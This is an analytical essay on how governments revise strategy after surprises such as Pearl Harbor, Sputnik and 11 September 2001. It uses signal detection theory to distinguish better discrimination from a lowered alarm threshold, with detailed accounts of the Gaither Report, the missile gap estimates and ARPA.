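# How Institutions Change Their Stance on Emerging Technology After a Surprise

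## What a surprise is, and how to tell better foresight from a changed alarm threshold

Governments and other institutions record many of their expectations about the dangers they are responsible for in national strategies, laws, technical standards and instructions to staff. Occasionally an event shows that these expectations were wrong. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Al-Qaeda's hijackers struck New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators in several places were still drafting rules with narrower kinds of AI in mind. After such events officials tend to revise their documents, often to emphasize uncertainty. It is harder to tell whether the revisions make anyone better at foreseeing the next danger, because a shock can make an institution more alert or more accurate,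 and outsiders can't tell which for quite a long time.

A *surprise episode* is an event that shows an institution its expectations were wrong on a matter it was responsible for. An event can qualify even if someone had warned of it, though the remedy depends greatly on whether anyone had. *Doctrine* is the standing guidance, partly written and partly habitual, that an institution uses to interpret a situation and decide what to do. *Risk posture* is how readily the institution acts against a possible danger, and whether it would rather err by acting against something harmless or by leaving something harmful alone. A *rewrite* is a formal revision of a strategy, law, order or standard after a surprise episode.

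A ministry can publish a new strategy while its staff carry on as before, and staff who have just lived through a disaster can become more easily alarmed without any change in written doctrine. The public presumably wants these changes to bring *anticipation*, the ability to tell real dangers from apparent ones early enough to act.

### Warnings that never came, and warnings nobody used

Much of the thinking about surprise goes back to Japan's bombing of the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, published *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* in 1962. According to RAND's summary in *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), she argued that the Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. A signal is evidence that points to the actual danger, and noise is everything that arrives alongside it, including evidence for dangers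 that never materialise. In a passage reproduced on a UNC course page, she writes that a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before the event but "always crystal clear" afterwards, because by then everyone knows which disaster it belonged to. The book was later used to interpret the Cuban missile crisis and the 2001 attacks, and Donald Rumsfeld reportedly made his staff read it when he was defence secretary.

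Pearl Harbor shows that an institution can have many warnings and still fail to act. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) reviews the record. In December 1940, Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, the commandant of the naval forces in Hawaii, cautioned his superiors that Japan would probably strike first with an air attack on Pearl Harbor. War games at the Naval War College opened with the same attack. On 27 November 1941 the Navy sent out a war warning, although its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack British Malaya. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar on Oahu picked up the incoming aircraft, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers and told the operators to disregard them. The two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Kimmel and General Short, could have acted on the information they had, but they waited for something clearer.

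That looks more like a failure to respond than a lack of information, and the political scientist Richard Betts built a general argument on similar cases. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), he argued that intelligence services usually do give warnings, and that surprise attacks happen because political leaders disbelieve them. Stalin had ample warning of the German invasion of 1941 but held back from defensive measures that might look provocative. Betts's earlier article *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) had already concluded that if people in authority often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, reformers who reorganise the analysts do not address the cause.

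Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, defined surprise more broadly still. In a passage that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints, he includes contingencies that occurred to no one and those that everybody assumed somebody else was handling. He also includes procrastination, drawn-out internal disagreement, and people's habit of holding back "until they are sure" that the moment for action has come, by which time they have usually missed it. In another passage of the foreword, quoted by the bookseller Powell's, he says the danger lies in a "poverty of expectations", in which officials watch competently enough for a few dangers they already know.

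A warning can therefore fail in three places, according to Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Analysts may misjudge the threat, the warning may get stuck or garbled on its way up the hierarchy, or it may arrive intact but reach people who do not want it. The same warning can also succeed with one audience and fail with another. American and British intelligence services warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine about three months ahead. The White House accepted the warning, but the French and German governments did not. Ikani traces part of their doubt to the false American claim, two decades earlier, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

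It matters where the failure happened because different failures need different fixes. Adding satellites and analysts does little about a minister who disbelieves the evidence, while making ministers more receptive helps only if there is evidence to show them. A dismissed warning found in the files afterwards doesn't prove a failure of response, because large institutions receive many warnings and most come to nothing. To judge the dismissal, one would want to know how many equally well-supported warnings the same people rightly dismissed, but histories of disasters rarely count those.

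### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory does count them. It grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft by radar. McClelland (2011) explains it for intelligence analysts in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*.

In any period, a danger is either present or absent, and the institution either raises an alarm or stays quiet, so there are four possible outcomes. An alarm about a real danger is a *hit*, and silence about a real danger is a *miss*. An alarm when there is no danger is a *false alarm*. The fourth outcome, silence when there is no danger, is by far the most common, and nobody gets credit for it.

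But evidence comes in degrees. If an analyst could summarize the strength of all the evidence from one period as a single number, quiet periods would produce mostly low numbers and occasionally high ones, since armies hold exercises and laboratories exaggerate. Dangerous periods would produce higher numbers on average, but if each set were drawn as a bell curve, the two curves would overlap. The institution has to choose a threshold and raise the alarm whenever the number exceeds it. Because the curves overlap, some errors are unavoidable, and the choice of threshold only determines whether they are false alarms or missed dangers.

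*Discrimination* is how well the institution tells real dangers from apparent ones. In the model, it is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width) and written d′ ("d prime"). An outsider can calculate it from a track record by converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to z-scores and subtracting: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). A rate's z-score is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of the curve lies. The threshold cancels out in the subtraction, so d′ does not depend on where the institution sets it.

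Suppose an institution goes through 100 periods, 10 of which contain a real danger. The curves start one standard deviation apart, with quiet periods centred on 0 and dangerous ones on 1, and the institution raises the alarm only when the evidence passes 1.5. After a surprise, it can either lower the threshold to 0.5 or keep the threshold and use better sources or better analysis to move the curves two standard deviations apart.

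| | Threshold | Distance between curves | Dangers caught, of 10 | False alarms, in 90 quiet periods | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surprise | 1.5 | 1 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 34% |
| After lowering the threshold | 0.5 | 1 | 6.9 | 27.8 | 20% |
| After improving discrimination | 1.5 | 2 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 53% |

Both changed institutions catch about seven dangers where the old one caught three, but one raises 28 false alarms and the other raises 6. Counting only the dangers caught would therefore make them look equally improved. The value of d′ is 1 for each of the first two rows and 2 for the last. The move from the first row to the second is a *threshold shift*, a change in how much evidence it takes to raise an alarm. It reduces either misses or false alarms by increasing the other, without changing the accuracy of judgment.

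A threshold shift can be the right choice. In the example, the institution gets nearly 4 extra hits and nearly 22 extra false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed nuclear attack obviously does. For an evacuation order that people have to believe the next time, or a ban on a useful technology, someone has to estimate and compare the harms. The shift becomes a problem when an institution presents it as better foresight, or does not know whether its foresight has improved or only its threshold has changed.

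The example also shows that one later episode is only weak evidence of whether a reform worked. The institution that changed nothing misses the next danger about seven times in ten, and the one with better discrimination misses it about three times in ten. A second disaster is therefore only a little over twice as likely if the reform did nothing as it is if the reform doubled the institution's discrimination. People routinely treat a second disaster as proof that the reform failed.

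Simple accuracy is also a poor guide when dangers are rare. In the table's first row, the institution gets 87 of 100 periods right, but one that never raised an alarm would get 90. *Analysis, War, and Decision* repeats a story about a man who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year people came to him predicting war, and every year he denied it. He said he had been wrong only twice, but those two errors were the world wars.

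The model works less well for new technology because it assumes that somebody has decided what the danger is and what would count as evidence of it. When a danger has never occurred, nobody knows where the second curve sits, and there may be no agreed scale to measure along. Schelling's "poverty of expectations" is one form of this problem. If no one is looking for a danger, the evidence for it goes unmeasured, and lowering the threshold for familiar dangers only produces more alarms about those.

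### Blame and the moving threshold

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), by the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, uses this framework to describe how an agency responds to political criticism. When critics attack the agency for a miss, it lowers its threshold. This produces false alarms and a reputation for crying wolf, so the agency raises the threshold again, which leads to the next miss. Tetlock and Mellers call this the beta-shift cycle, after the symbol for the threshold, and they call the political game behind it "accountability ping-pong". Their main example is the US intelligence agencies, which critics blamed for failing to piece together the evidence before September 2001, and then for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq.

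People who know how something turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was, and they judge a decision by its result more than by the reasoning behind it. So an agency that did everything right but was unlucky is treated the same as one that was careless. Tetlock and Mellers write in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that unless accountability changes what information analysts use or how they use it, "all it can do is change the relative mix of errors". Experiments on which kinds of accountability change analysts' use of information have had mixed results.

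Numerous laboratory experiments show people moving their thresholds when the consequences of misses or false alarms change, but the evidence that real institutions do the same is weaker. McClelland cites two incidents in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the American warship USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors; the Americans had tracked the aircraft and not judged it hostile. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks it likely that the first event made commanders readier to fire. That is a reasonable guess, but two incidents cannot separate a shifted threshold from bad luck on either day, and the same is true of September 2001 and Iraq. McClelland also suspects that parts of one organisation can move in opposite directions, with terrorism analysts learning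 that over-warning is safe while analysts of weapons programmes learned from Iraq to hold back.

Tornado warnings give a much better measurement, because the United States has about a thousand tornadoes a year and records how the warnings perform. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) tracks warnings from 1986 to 2016. Forecasters warned in advance of about a quarter of tornadoes at the start of that period and nearly 70% by the early 2000s, while the proportion of warnings that proved false slowly fell. That combination indicates better discrimination, although according to Glahn (2005), an earlier paper by Brooks found part of the 1990s gain consistent with a changed threshold alone.

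The pattern changed in 2012, when forecasters began issuing shorter warnings and, it seems, put more weight on avoiding false alarms. False alarms declined, but the share of tornadoes with advance warning also fell, from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016, and the average notice shrank from nearly 19 minutes to under 16. Some of the drop may come from the shorter warnings themselves, since a tornado has less time to occur during one. A student paper by Chatwin et al. links the change to public calls for fewer false alarms after the tornado outbreak of 2011. If that is right, the agency became slower to warn after a disaster, so not every shock makes an institution quicker to raise the alarm. Brooks and Correia inferred what the service valued from the warnings it issued. Official policy would have revealed much less, since it gave forecasters wide discretion.

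Intelligence agencies have nothing like this record, partly because they write too vaguely to produce one. Tetlock and Mellers regard the vagueness as a sensible defence. An agency that expects blame whatever happens will hedge its estimates until no event could contradict them. McClelland searched several years of unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the American agencies, and found that analysts hardly used the scale of probability words defined in the opening boilerplate. They mostly wrote "could". Readers therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether analysts are acknowledging uncertainty out of honesty or fear.

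A warning that works may lead the attacker to call off the attack, and the warning is then recorded as a false alarm. A count of false alarms will therefore overstate the failures of any institution whose warnings lead to action, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

Betts expects less from intelligence reform than Tetlock and Mellers do. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) quotes his later book *Enemies of Intelligence* as saying that even "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures", and that ambitious reform may do more damage than it repairs. Tetlock and Mellers answer that nobody knows how close the agencies already are to the best achievable accuracy. They admit that the improved curves they draw are speculation, but argue that even a slightly lower chance of a multibillion-dollar fiasco would pay for a multimillion-dollar programme of measurement.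 They also saw no sign that anyone had tested whether the analysts' compulsory training courses work. Their argument for measurement is stronger, since Betts's pessimism is also a claim about accuracy that nobody has measured, but his warning that reform can do harm still stands.

### When uncertainty is a good reason to wait

A threshold describes a choice, made at one moment, between raising the alarm and staying quiet. In practice, an institution can also wait and find out more. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, considers an analyst who must either alert the decision-maker now or wait for clearer signals while the situation changes fast. The *value of waiting* is what the institution gains by postponing the decision until it knows more.

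Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real. If it is real and nobody acts, the harm costs 100. Acting costs 10 and removes the danger completely. Acting at once therefore costs 10, and never acting costs 20 on average. Now let the institution wait until it learns the truth. Four times out of five there was no danger, and waiting has cost nothing. One time in five the danger is real, and then it depends on timing. Let q be the chance that the harm strikes before the truth comes out. With probability q the institution loses 100, and otherwise it acts in time and pays 10. The average cost of waiting is

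0.2 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 2 + 18q.

If the harm cannot come first, q is 0 and waiting costs 2, which is 8 less than acting at once. If the harm is certain to come first, q is 1 and waiting costs 20, the same as never acting. Waiting and acting at once cost the same when 2 + 18q = 10, or q ≈ 0.44. Above that, the institution should act at once, even though the probability of danger is still only 20%.

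The break-even value of q depends on the other numbers. At a 50% chance of real danger, waiting is better only if q is below about 0.11. At 5%, waiting is always better than acting at once. If acting is hard to reverse, as with a statute or a military strike, the full loss from acting might be 15, which would raise the break-even value to about 0.71. If most of the harm could be repaired afterwards, reducing the loss from 100 to 30, the expected loss from waiting would be at most 6, so waiting would always be better.

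All of the saving from waiting comes from learning. If an institution waits, learns nothing and then acts on the same evidence, its average cost is 10 + 18q, which is never less than the cost of acting on the first day. Waiting delays action, and it moves the two curves further apart only if the institution has some way to learn more.

Any estimate of q has to cover the time needed to respond as well as the time needed to learn. Ikani takes from the literature on the Vietnam War's Tet Offensive the idea that a warning loses its value after a critical point, because defences take time to mobilise. By the time the last warning messages reached Hawaii on the morning of 7 December 1941, it may have been too late to act effectively. Estimating q also requires a definition of "until we are sure". Copple describes American officers who spent more than 90 minutes trying to agree on what would count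 as unambiguous warning of a war, and who finished with stronger and more divergent views than they started with. Copple advises writing plans that can start from ambiguous warning. An institution can also fix a *trigger*, a condition set in advance that obliges it to act once the condition is met, so that people argue about what counts as clear before the evidence comes in.

### What to ask after a surprise

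The same questions apply to Sputnik, the American strategies and intelligence reforms after 2001, the surprise attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023, and the responses since 2022 to ChatGPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

1. What warning existed, who had it, and where did it stop? A warning in the file counts for more if the same people were not also receiving a dozen others of equal weight.

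2. Did the rewrite change the threshold or the discrimination? New sources, new tests and a habit of scoring past judgments could improve discrimination. An instruction to take threats more seriously, or to stop exaggerating them, moves the threshold.

3. If the new text counsels waiting, does it specify what the institution will learn, by when, and what it must then do? Without those three things the arithmetic above gives no support for delay.

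4. What happened at the next surprise, and how many false alarms came in between?

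## Sputnik, 1957: the Gaither Report, ARPA and the missile gap

Sputnik 1, an aluminium sphere slightly larger than a basketball, began circling the Earth every 100 minutes on 4 October 1957. The American public and press had not expected the Soviet Union to launch the first satellite, but officials had. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley (2017) found from declassified files that the government had expected a Soviet satellite by the end of 1957.

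American planners had anticipated the political effects of a satellite launch years before Sputnik. In 1946 General Curtis LeMay, who oversaw research for the Army's air staff, asked RAND, then a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, to study satellites. RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) predicted that a successful launch would have repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb. In 1955 the National Security Council, the president's committee for defence and foreign policy, warned in *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program* (NSC 5520) that the first country to launch would gain considerable prestige. It added that people would connect the satellite with long-range missiles, so a Soviet first might weaken other countries' resolve to resist Moscow. In an annex, Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to President Eisenhower, called the contest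 "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

The warning about prestige was accurate, and it reached the right people two years early. The Council approved a small scientific satellite in May 1955, and the president's press secretary announced it that July in *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (Hagerty, 1955). But the Council did not want the satellite to delay military missiles, and the Pentagon chose a new Navy rocket, Vanguard, to launch it, although the Army had one closer to ready. Eisenhower's officials had ranked prestige below missiles, and they learned how much prestige mattered when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

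Officials themselves had misjudged Soviet progress on missiles. A rocket that can orbit a satellite can, with some further work on guidance and re-entry, carry a warhead to another continent. American agencies had expected the first usable Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 or 1961. After the Soviets tested one in August 1957 and then launched two satellites, the agencies brought the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, as the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) reported. They concluded that they had underestimated Soviet progress by about two years, and for the next four years they mostly overestimated it.

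### The Gaither Report

Work on the Gaither Report, the study people most associate with Sputnik, began before the satellite's launch. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, the National Security Council commissioned it in April 1957 as one of several studies on whether the federal government should build fallout shelters, which protect people from radioactive dust but not from blast. The report is named after H. Rowan Gaither, a California lawyer who led the work until he fell ill in September. More than ninety people took part. The group, officially called the Security Resources Panel (1957), presented its findings to the Council on 7 November, four days after the launch of the second Sputnik.

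The panel believed that the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in developing ICBMs. Its members wrote that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to launch a missile attack against which the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, would be almost defenceless. They set out a timetable in an appendix, which Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production later printed in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). They expected the worst period to start in 1959 or early 1960 and last until 1961 or 1962, when the Soviets would have ICBMs and the Americans would probably have neither a comparable force nor radar to warn of a missile attack.

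The panel handled uncertainty unevenly. After a page of figures on Soviet forces, it conceded in a footnote that none of the numbers could be known precisely, though it called their approximate size well established. Later it complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and how fast they were changing. It wrote in the main text that the Soviets "may" be able to mount a missile attack by 1959, but in the appendix that they "will probably" have a significant capability by then. It ended the main text with a warning that the risk would be unacceptable unless the country acted at once.

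These views are compatible, because weak evidence of a danger can justify haste if the harm might arrive before better evidence does, as in the previous section's arithmetic of waiting. But that argument needs at least a rough probability, which the panel never gave. The panel was more careful about blast shelters, which cost more and which engineers did not yet know how to design. It advised putting off the decision for a year, doing the research in the meantime, and then comparing blast shelters with better air defence.

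The proposals would have cost about $44 billion over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. The panel's highest priorities, which accounted for $19 billion, were to keep bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, spread them over more bases, and increase the planned first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. The other $25 billion would go on air and missile defences and a nationwide programme of fallout shelters. The panel also urged the government to use every available means of getting "hard intelligence" about the Soviet Union, even at some risk. This request for better discrimination took up a few lines in a document mostly about forces and shelters.

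### What Eisenhower refused

Eisenhower met members of the panel three days before the formal presentation. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that he agreed SAC should disperse its aircraft but disputed the timing of the danger. He thought that aircraft would remain the main means of attack for five years, that the United States could strike the heavier blow throughout, and that the critical period would come at the end. He said Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years but not indefinitely, and he objected to "government by crisis". He had also seen photographs from the U-2 spy plane, which most of the panel probably had not.

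At the presentation, Eisenhower asked whether the panel wanted to bring back economic controls. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that if Americans built shelters and their European allies could not, the United States could write those allies off. Dulles also feared that spending on shelters would take money from the economic side of the Cold War. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Eisenhower remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme whatever it did to the people.

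The Council settled the shelter question on 16 January 1958, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records the debate. Leo Hoegh, the civil defence administrator, wanted to spend $22.5 billion, about $125 a person, on a programme that he said might save 50 million lives. Vice President Nixon said that if 60 million people died without shelters and 40 million with them, the country would be finished either way. Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, doubted that city taxpayers would pay for shelters that did not protect cities. Budget officials calculated that existing taxes could cover the panel's top priorities, but that adding shelters would leave a five-year deficit of $19 billion.

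The Council declined to start the national programme and recorded that cost had not been the deciding factor. It accepted the concept of fallout shelter but put off acting on it until a committee reported. It also scheduled twelve reports from the Defense Department on the military proposals, each with a due date, but did not require anyone to carry the proposals out. In 1976, Congress's Joint Committee found that the Gaither Report had little immediate effect on strategic programmes, though the Kennedy administration later obtained money for many of the weapons the report had recommended.

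The panel was right that SAC's bombers were vulnerable even without Soviet missiles. After the November presentation, its director, Robert Sprague, privately told Eisenhower how few of them could have taken off within the likely warning time on a recent day. Soviet bombers could have exploited that weakness in 1957. Because the panel identified a real vulnerability, it is hard to call the Gaither Report simply a false alarm, even though it was badly wrong about the size of the threat.

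### Counting missiles that were not there

The numbers behind the alarm came from the National Intelligence Estimates, in which the American agencies pool their judgments. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate issued that December, expected a first force of up to ten prototype missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It judged that the Soviets could have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after them, or between mid-1960 and mid-1962. This was an estimate of what Soviet factories and builders could manage, but readers could easily take it for a forecast.

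The direct evidence about the new test range was four launches, two of which had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy dissented in a footnote, arguing that the other two had been rehearsals for the satellite launches and that the real missile tests had not begun.

In January 1958 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told the Council that the Soviets had fired no ICBM since early September. Eisenhower, who said he was shooting from the hip, guessed that the Soviets were in trouble, because in his experience armies test a weapon more often as it nears completion. The CIA (1959) recorded that analysts had moved the first date in their forecast back by six months because there were fewer firings than expected. The date for 500 missiles moved back with it, because the assumed rate of construction stayed the same.

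By 1960 analysts had re-examined all the evidence and could identify no Soviet ICBM unit or launching site beyond the test range. They still believed that series production was under way, and in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* they cited the time that had passed since 1957 and the generally successful tests. They were inferring missiles from what they thought a capable and determined rival would have built by then. In April 1960 a working group of analysts reported that the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, was the only operational site, while the estimate then in force projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

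The agencies also disagreed with one another, as CIA staff set out in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June 1961 estimate gave a main figure of 50 to 100 launchers, and in it the CIA (1961) explained at some length why considerable uncertainty should exist. According to a memorandum of 6 September, published by the State Department, estimates within the agencies ran from "a few" to 125. Later that month the agencies cut the main figure to 10 to 25, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

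| Date of estimate | Whose | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | For when |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | 500 possible | mid-1960 to mid-1962 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 | mid-1961 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 | mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate, with some agencies disagreeing | 50–100 | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | All agencies except the Air Force | 10–25 | September 1961 |
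| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | about 50 | mid-1961 |
| Actual | | 4, or 6 with the test range | 1961 |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the real number at four. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet rocketry, counts six launch pads, four at Plesetsk in northern Russia and two at Tyuratam, and the Federation of American Scientists also gives six. By either count, even the low end of the sharply reduced estimate was too high.

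Almost all of the analysts' errors were false alarms, in which they predicted Soviet launchers that were never built. This pattern is consistent with a lower threshold for warning of a threat after the embarrassment of 1957, when the first Soviet ICBMs appeared earlier than the agencies had predicted. The military services' own interests may also have affected the estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The record cannot separate these explanations. John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and after he took office his administration had to admit that it did not exist.

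### Photographs, and whether Sputnik produced them

The main new source for the September 1961 estimate was Corona, a satellite that photographed the Soviet Union and dropped its film back to Earth in capsules. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who began spying for Britain and the United States that spring, also helped. The published version of the estimate has its sources blacked out.

The new coverage clearly improved the analysts' discrimination. Many areas that they had suspected of hiding ICBMs turned out to contain none. Of the five complexes that they now listed as confirmed or possible, they had previously suspected three and missed two, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma. The photographs reduced both false alarms and misses, which a threshold shift cannot do. The estimate of medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, stayed almost unchanged at 250 to 300 launchers, so the analysts had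 not simply become more optimistic.

Most of this effort was under way before Sputnik. CIA planners were working out how to photograph the Kapustin Yar missile range in time for its 1955 launchings, and complained that unclear national policy on overflights had delayed them. U-2s began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. NSC 5520 had recommended developing reconnaissance satellites along with the scientific one, and the Air Force had a contractor working on them by 1956.

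Sputnik seems mainly to have sped up the American reconnaissance satellite programme. In February 1958 Eisenhower approved Corona as a separate secret project, run by the CIA and the Air Force under the public name Discoverer. The State Department's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting* (1959) records that by the following spring he had put Discoverer on the list of top-priority programmes. Sputnik also flew over dozens of countries without their permission and hardly any of them protested, which made it harder for Moscow to object to American satellites later. Corona failed a dozen times before August 1960, when a capsule came back with pictures of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had covered. The Soviets had shot down a U-2 that May, ending the flights over their country. Without Sputnik the satellites would probably have come anyway, but perhaps a year or more later, a delay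 that would have mattered a good deal in 1960 and 1961.

Better pictures improved counts of existing weapons more than forecasts of what Soviet leaders would decide. In September 1962 U.S. intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that Khrushchev would station nuclear missiles in Cuba. A U-2 photographed them there in October, before most were ready to fire. In 1974 the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed the estimates of the 1960s and found that, after the missile gap, analysts had repeatedly predicted fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviets built. This looks like the swing from over-warning to under-warning that Tetlock and Mellers describe, and it happened despite excellent satellites.

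### ARPA and the surprises that did not happen

The other lasting result was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which McElroy created on 7 February 1958. Eisenhower had told Gaither's group in November 1957 that McElroy was preparing to put all future weapons development under a single director. He was answering a complaint about rivalry between the Army, Navy and Air Force, which John McCloy, a banker on the panel, said was spreading to industry and universities. ARPA became DARPA in 1972, when the Pentagon added "Defense" to its name.

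The founding directive made ARPA responsible for whatever advanced projects the defence secretary assigned to it, and did not mention surprise. The agency's leaders later described its purpose as preventing technological surprise, and DARPA now adds that the United States should create such surprises itself. The agency has no duty to issue warnings. It employs programme managers for a few years each, and they pay companies and universities to try things that the armed services would not. In principle this helps with Schelling's "poverty of expectations", since a country that has tried to build something is less likely to be surprised when a rival succeeds.

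ARPA spent its first year largely on space, then lost the civilian work to NASA, founded in 1958, and most of the military work to the services. The best evidence that it prevented surprise comes from its next work, a programme called Vela that funded research on detecting secret nuclear tests. Vela included a worldwide network of standardised seismographs and, from 1963, satellites that watched for explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Seismologists had to learn to discriminate underground explosions from earthquakes, and they got much better at it. They could measure their accuracy against known earthquakes and announced tests.

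In 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion. A White House panel led by Jack Ruina, a former director of ARPA, concluded that it probably was not one, but other experts still think it was.

The achievements that DARPA's admirers usually list are weaker evidence that the agency can anticipate surprises. The first stealth aircraft and the computer network that grew into the internet were American advances that surprised others. In 2013 the agency gave Moderna up to $25 million to develop RNA medicines, which helped the company make a Covid-19 vaccine quickly in 2020. Nobody at DARPA had foreseen that particular pandemic, so the grant shows useful preparation more than anticipation.

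Surprises that never occurred are even harder to count. Suppose that serious technological surprises arrive at random, once a decade on average, and that an effective agency halves the rate. The chance of a decade without one is then 37% if the agency achieves nothing and 61% if it works, so ten quiet years would be weak evidence that it works. Three quiet decades would be stronger evidence, since the chances are 5% and 22%, but over that time Corona's successors, larger research budgets and the collapse of the Soviet Union also changed the rate. There is also no agreed list of surprises to count, and the agency's supporters and critics would draw up different ones.

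The phrase "Sputnik moment" is now in common use, and commentators applied it to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then the senior American military officer, said that China's test of a hypersonic weapon, a manoeuvring glider that flies many times faster than sound, was very close to a Sputnik moment. DARPA had already been working on this technology. It flew such a glider in 2010 and 2011 and lost it within minutes both times.

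## 11 September 2001: how US strategy documents wrote about uncertainty

The Gaither panel treated thin evidence about the Soviet Union as a reason to hurry. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American planners lost the rival they had measured their forces against, and uncertainty became a main theme of their documents a decade before the attacks on New York and Washington. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 1991 that he was running out of demons and was "down to Kim Il Sung and Castro" (Conetta and Knight, *Dueling with Uncertainty*, 1998).

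### The 1997 review and the "uncertainty hawks"

In 1996 Congress ordered the Pentagon to reassess its strategy and forces in a Quadrennial Defense Review, and the first one appeared in May 1997. In *Report of the Quadrennial Defense Review*, Cohen (1997), the defence secretary, conceded that his department could not predict the challenges beyond its normal planning period, and wrote that the strategy accepted this uncertainty. He kept the requirement that American forces be able to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time. He also expected the defence budget to stay at about $250 billion a year, 38% below its 1985 level.

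Conetta and Knight, of the Project on Defense Alternatives, thought the US military budget should have fallen much further. In 1986 the United States spent two-thirds as much on its military as its potential enemies combined, and in 1995 it spent 76% more than they did. They blamed a group they called "uncertainty hawks", who had shifted from assessing the strength of known enemies to considering what might conceivably happen. James Winnefeld, a RAND analyst, wanted to free planners from the "tyranny of scenario plausibility".

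Pentagon planners also prepared for "wild cards", such as losing access to important foreign bases. They considered each one unlikely but thought there was a better than even chance that at least one would happen. For example, if ten independent events each have a 7% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%. But the department would have to prepare for all ten to be ready for whichever occurred. Conetta and Knight objected that the hawks were "lowering the threshold of alarm" until no defence could be sufficient. In signal detection terms, they were describing a threshold shift, though no surprise had prompted it.

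Their own forecast also had a gap. They expected the unconventional threat to come mainly from missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and to endanger mostly American operations abroad. In September 2001, nineteen hijackers used airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people in the United States. A commission that Cohen set up had warned in 1999 that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers, and Cohen's review had listed terrorism among the threats that deserved more money. The Pentagon therefore had a general warning, among many others, but its force was designed for two regional wars and was little use against this attack.

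### Planning without a named enemy

The Department of Defense's second review, the *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), moved from *threat-based* to *capabilities-based* planning. In threat-based planning, officials name an enemy, count its tanks and aircraft, and work out what they need to defeat it. In capabilities-based planning, they start from how an enemy might fight, for instance by firing missiles at American bases or attacking satellites, and build forces that could cope whoever the enemy turned out to be. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld justified the change in the report by saying that the United States could be "clear about trends, but uncertain about events". He wrote that Americans should try hard to avoid surprise but must also learn to expect it.

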